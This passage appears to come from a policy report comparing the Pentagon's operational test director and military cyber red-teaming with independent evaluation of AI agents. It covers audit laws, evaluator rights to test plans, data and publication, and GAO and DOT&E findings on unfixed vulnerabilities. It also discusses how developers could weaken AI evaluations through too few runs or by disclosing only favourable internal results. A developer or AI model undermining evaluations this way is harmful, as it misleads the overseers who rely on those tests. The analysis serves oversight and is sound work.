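An auditor may check compliance without testing anything. A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow the rules, and an AI auditor might similarly check whether a developer followed its own safety procedures. If those procedures called for ten short runs with poor tools, the developer could pass the audit even though the runs badly underestimated the agent's abilities. The operational test director has to judge whether the test itself was adequate, which is harder and more useful.

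State laws in Illinois and California offer a firmer basis than a pledge, because a developer can't withdraw from a law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The disclosure would show if a developer used none, but it could still make a brief, restricted evaluation look adequate.

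Title 10 suggests what to look for in an audit law. A strong law would bar the developer from choosing an auditor who helped build the model, and would require someone other than the developer to review any exceptions. It would let the auditor decide which records matter, and specify who receives the report and whether the developer can change it first. If a law leaves these points to a contract between the auditor and the developer, the auditor will be about as independent as a commercial tester.

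### What could AI evaluators copy without a purchase decision?

The director's powers work partly because the Defense Department is the buyer. If a program office refuses a test, the Department can decline to buy the weapon in quantity, and the contractor has few other customers. An AI developer can sell to millions of people without an evaluator's approval. A government could make independent tests a condition of its purchases, but a company that earned most of its money elsewhere could ignore the condition.

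The director approves a plan, obtains data and sends a report, but other people decide what to buy. An AI evaluator could do the same three things under a contract or law that left the release decision with the developer.

**Approval of the test plan** would let the evaluator set the model version, tools, state of the safeguards, time limit and number of runs before anyone saw a result. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts, the evaluator would need at least 59 runs, all of them failures (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $9,900. If the developer would pay for only ten runs, even ten failures would give far less confidence, and an evaluator with the director's power over funding would refuse the plan. Without a purchase decision, the evaluator could penalize the developer by withholding its name, so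 the developer couldn't call the test independent.

Evaluators need rights to data because a developer may have run tests they don't know about. If a developer ran four internal evaluations, with success rates of 20%, 35%, 60% and 70%, it could hand over only the first two and truthfully say that both were genuine. Under a rule like section 139's, the evaluator would decide which records were necessary and could ask for all four.

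These records may contain trade secrets, customers' data or working exploits, so developers have good reason to be careful with them. The Department has the same problem with classified programs and handles it with security clearances and secure rooms. An embedded evaluator could read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises.

Evaluators should keep their own copy of the evidence behind their conclusions. The director's office lost access to its test data for two months when a contract stopped, even though the law gave the director a right to see it. GAO has asked whether the Department needs its own repository. An evaluator who can read logs only on the developer's computers could lose access to them if the two disagree.

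A separate channel for publication would stop a developer from editing or burying a report. The director's annual report is a fair model. The services can comment on the draft, but the director sets the deadline, prints their comments in an appendix, and can publish without them if they are late. An AI evaluator could give a developer two weeks to correct errors and point out details that would help attackers. The evaluator would then send the full report to a government body and publish a version without those details on its own website. The removal of the director's reports is a good reason to write public release into the agreement and to deposit copies elsewhere.

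A developer could still refuse to sign such an agreement, and without a law nobody could compel it. Publishing refusals would partly address this. The director's annual report must include an assessment of every waiver of a test requirement and every departure from one during the year, and an AI evaluator could similarly publish what it had requested and what each developer had refused. Customers, insurers and legislators could then see whether a company had denied access to its training checkpoints or allowed two days for a test that needed twenty.

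## How well has the doctrine worked for weapons?

The Defense Department's operational test director can report a weakness to Congress, but somebody else has to fix it. The success of the department's cyber testing therefore depends on both whether testers found real vulnerabilities and whether anyone changed the weapons as a result. There is strong evidence that testers found real vulnerabilities, but the evidence on whether the weapons changed is thinner, and much of it is discouraging.

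### What the test teams achieved

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on test reports from 2012 to 2017 for selected weapons and on interviews with officials from nine programs. Nearly all major programs operationally tested in those years had vulnerabilities that could stop a mission.

In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several programs had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, so the testers looked them up online. One test had to stop for safety reasons after the team had only scanned the system.

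The defenders often failed to notice the test attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so the operators ignored it. An inspection of the equipment would have found that alarm installed and working, and it took an attack on a working crew to reveal the problem.

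Many program officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test. They pointed to the security controls they had installed.

GAO's examples don't show how common each failure was. Some programs did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or nearsiders. A test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months trying to break it.

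### Why the tests understated the danger

Most of the tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in a 40-hour week. An enemy working at the same rate for 50 weeks would have a more than 99% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^50).

The testers had little time, so they looked for the easiest way in and did not explore other routes. They mostly imitated attackers of nascent to moderate skill and generally did not test industrial control systems. One team could not attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon relied on, and another could not attack through classified networks.

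Some program officials made the opposite complaint, that the testers had more access and design information than an enemy would. Officials from the test organizations and the National Security Agency replied that this help made up for the testers' limited time and money. That is a good argument when the enemy is a state that can study a weapon for years, but a weaker one when the enemy is a criminal who has only a week.

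GAO's study also shows the problem better than it shows whether the Department's solution worked. Weapons take years to develop, so GAO expected most of these results to reflect policies older than the reforms that began in 2014, when Gilmore introduced the two-stage procedure. Programs could also have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

### What the annual reports add

The operational test director's annual reports cover later years and two kinds of testing, the first being operational tests of systems the Department is buying. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported nearly 70 such cyber events in fiscal 2018. In DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity*, the director counted more than 60 across 36 programs and noted that most of the events used much weaker attacks than an advanced adversary would.

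The other kind takes place at working headquarters, usually during exercises. It covers the military services and the combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or a field such as transport. The table uses MeriTalk's figures for fiscal 2018, the director's 2019 chapter, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for 2021, and DOT&E's chapters titled *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for 2022 and 2023.

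| Fiscal year | Assessments of commands and services | How the defenders did | Condition of the red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 | Red teams found it harder to get in | Less capable than advanced adversaries |
| 2019 | Nearly 40 | Few rapid detections or effective responses | None could routinely match an advanced state |
| 2021 | 45 | Well-trained defenders protected critical missions better | Stretched thin by demand |
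| 2022 | 49 | At least two commands stopped red teams that already had network access | Large gap with advanced adversaries |
| 2023 | Nine commands and four services | Outer defenses mostly worked, but red teams usually succeeded once inside | Many experienced operators had left |

Defenders improved in fiscal 2018, but *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) quotes the director's estimate that the improvements were "not outpacing the growing capabilities of potential adversaries".

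Some basic weaknesses kept recurring. In fiscal 2019, faults in passwords and other credentials were still among the three most common of eleven types of vulnerability. Red teams used stolen credentials to move across networks and take information at will. GAO suggested that old mistakes reappear in new weapons partly because the Department usually classifies vulnerabilities in fielded systems as Top Secret or higher, so a designer may never hear that the same design has already failed elsewhere.

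The annual reports contain much less evidence about recovery. In 2019, the director saw very few cases of a unit recovering from a cyberattack, partly because most exercises and tests didn't let red teams do serious damage. Commanders worried that a disruption would spoil the rest of the training. The doctrine is meant to determine whether units can carry out their missions under attack by an advanced adversary, but by 2022 DOT&E still had limited data on this.

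### Too few red teams

The shortage of skilled attackers affected the quality of the tests as well as their number. In 2019, DOT&E reported that most red teams worked at the moderate threat level or below. Several certified teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them.

The office tried to make the attacks more realistic with *persistent cyber operations*, in which a red team stays on a network for much longer than the usual one or two weeks. These operations found critical vulnerabilities that earlier tests had missed. But by 2021 there were too few planners and operators to keep them going, and DOT&E described them as more "part-time" than persistent.

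In 2023, DOT&E expected the Department to need many years to replace the experienced operators who had left. Pay is part of the problem. GAO cited a 2014 RAND estimate that the best specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the Department's pay scale.

According to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), the annual report for fiscal 2024 described similar problems, with testers lacking adequate facilities, tools and expertise for several technologies, including cyber. Fewer people have overseen the testers since the 2025 cuts. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported GAO's view that the cuts constrain "the depth and breadth of oversight". Red teams have therefore rarely been able to imitate the advanced threat that testers must now assume for every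 system.

### Findings that nobody acted on

GAO found that one program had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Program officials said they had identified a solution but it had not been put in place because of contractor error. In another test, the red team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

A program can reasonably leave some flaws unfixed. DOT&E considers it probably impossible to patch everything, because attackers can develop ways to exploit most new vulnerabilities within 30 days, and it advises concentrating on flaws that threaten a mission. By that standard, fixing one dangerous flaw and leaving 19 harmless ones would be a good choice. But in the case GAO described, testers used the uncorrected flaws to take control of the system.

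The Department's Inspector General examined the same problem in the *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* of March 2020. The full report is classified, but in its public recommendations the Inspector General told the head of US Southern Command to rank the uncorrected vulnerabilities that red teams had found and fix the most dangerous immediately. Any that the command couldn't fix at once had to go into a plan it had approved, which would at least make someone responsible for the delay.

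The DoD Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) also called for a Department-wide analysis of how many red teams the Department needed and how many people each should have. The federal inspectors general's website has listed this recommendation and the one to Southern Command as open, though the work may have gone further than the listing shows.

The Department's main response, the red team instruction of January 2024, came nearly four years after the audit. Its common certification rules address the uneven standards, but they can't make up for the shortage of operators. The instruction also requires tested organizations to produce a correction plan, but that doesn't guarantee they will fix the problems.

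Across the Department, cybersecurity problems often go unfixed. In 2020, the Inspector General reviewed 656 recommendations from audits of all kinds and found that the Department had closed 197, or 30%. Some of the 459 still open dated back to 2011.

### Decisions that went ahead anyway

The Department sometimes deployed systems despite poor test results. It installed the Joint Regional Security Stacks, a set of network defenses, on its main unclassified network even though several assessments had indicated that they did not help against realistic threats. DOT&E blamed a schedule-driven deployment.

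Sometimes testers did not produce the results at all. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the test of an Air Force system for planning how to move people and equipment to a war. The Air Force's testers departed from the plan the director had approved and collected only survey responses, which did not provide enough data to judge whether the system could survive a cyberattack. The Air Force approved full deployment in December 2024 anyway, and the director's office dropped the program from its oversight list the following July.

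US Cyber Command accredits the Department's red teams and also runs the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems for conducting cyber operations. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) placed the architecture under oversight in fiscal 2019. In the 2025 edition of its annual report, DOT&E still had too little data to evaluate whether the architecture could support its missions under attack, and it repeated recommendations from 2023 and 2024.

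Other tests did influence decisions. After a favorable assessment in 2021, the Department chose Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a program that protects individual computers, for the whole Navy. In 2023, DOT&E reported that commands "almost always" did better in later assessments. Its assessment teams explain each successful attack, offer help with repairs, and return to see whether the same attack still works, a process the office calls "find-fix-verify". A weapons program that receives a list of flaws but no return visit has less reason to finish the repairs.

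### What the public can't check

The director's office puts its detailed findings on each command in a classified report. The latest edition of its public report also leaves the cyber results for the F-22A fighter and the EA-37B electronic attack aircraft to classified reports. Publishing a list of uncorrected flaws would help an enemy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the same flaw appears in consecutive tests.

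The unclassified reports have become harder to find too. The annual reports disappeared from the office's website in July 2026, but POGO found that the office had removed only the links and that the files were still there on August 17. The Department said the removal would strengthen operational security. Viewing the list of programs under oversight now requires a government identity card. POGO cites a law other than section 139 that requires the Department to post reports to Congress online. If that law covers the annual reports, removing the links made the Department's compliance doubtful.

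The Inspector General had also started an audit of whether weapons programs corrected the vulnerabilities that cyber testing found. DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) appears to have ended early, since the file name of a January 2020 memorandum about it contains the word "TERMINATION". A completed audit could have shown whether findings changed what the Department fielded.

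### What the record can't prove

Even full access to the test reports wouldn't show how much testing improved the weapons' security. The Department seldom publishes its successes, such as a program fixing a vulnerable radio before an enemy could exploit it. It also has no comparable group of untested weapons. GAO noted that untested systems are not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones, and the Department may test its most important or most connected systems first.

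The commands' improvement may have come from the assessments, from buying better software, or from defenders learning the red teams' habits. DOT&E runs the assessment program, so it has an interest in showing that the program works.

The Department could measure whether testing makes weapons harder to hack by choosing at random which fielded systems to assess first, since it doesn't have enough testers to assess them all at once. A year later, the same red teams would attack systems from both groups. If testing cut the share of systems they could take control of from 80% to 50%, the study would need about 40 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The director's office monitored cyber tests of 36 acquisition programs in fiscal 2019, so such a study would probably take several years.

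### Who has to act on the findings?

For an organization that copies the Department's procedure, follow-up can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose Standard's dispatch system has 40 flaws. A thorough test finds 20 and the program office fixes one, as in GAO's example, leaving 39. A quicker test finds only ten, but the office must fix them before the system can enter service. It fixes nine, leaving 31.

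Before the test begins, the organization should name someone with the authority and money to make repairs. It should also set a deadline and decide what happens if the repairs are late. The person in charge of repairs should be able to leave a flaw alone, but only by signing a written reason. The testers should then return to repeat their attacks and try some new ones. Otherwise, testers may spend their limited time in the next test rediscovering flaws already found in the last one.

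AI developers need the same arrangements, as OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings before the Hugging Face breach showed.
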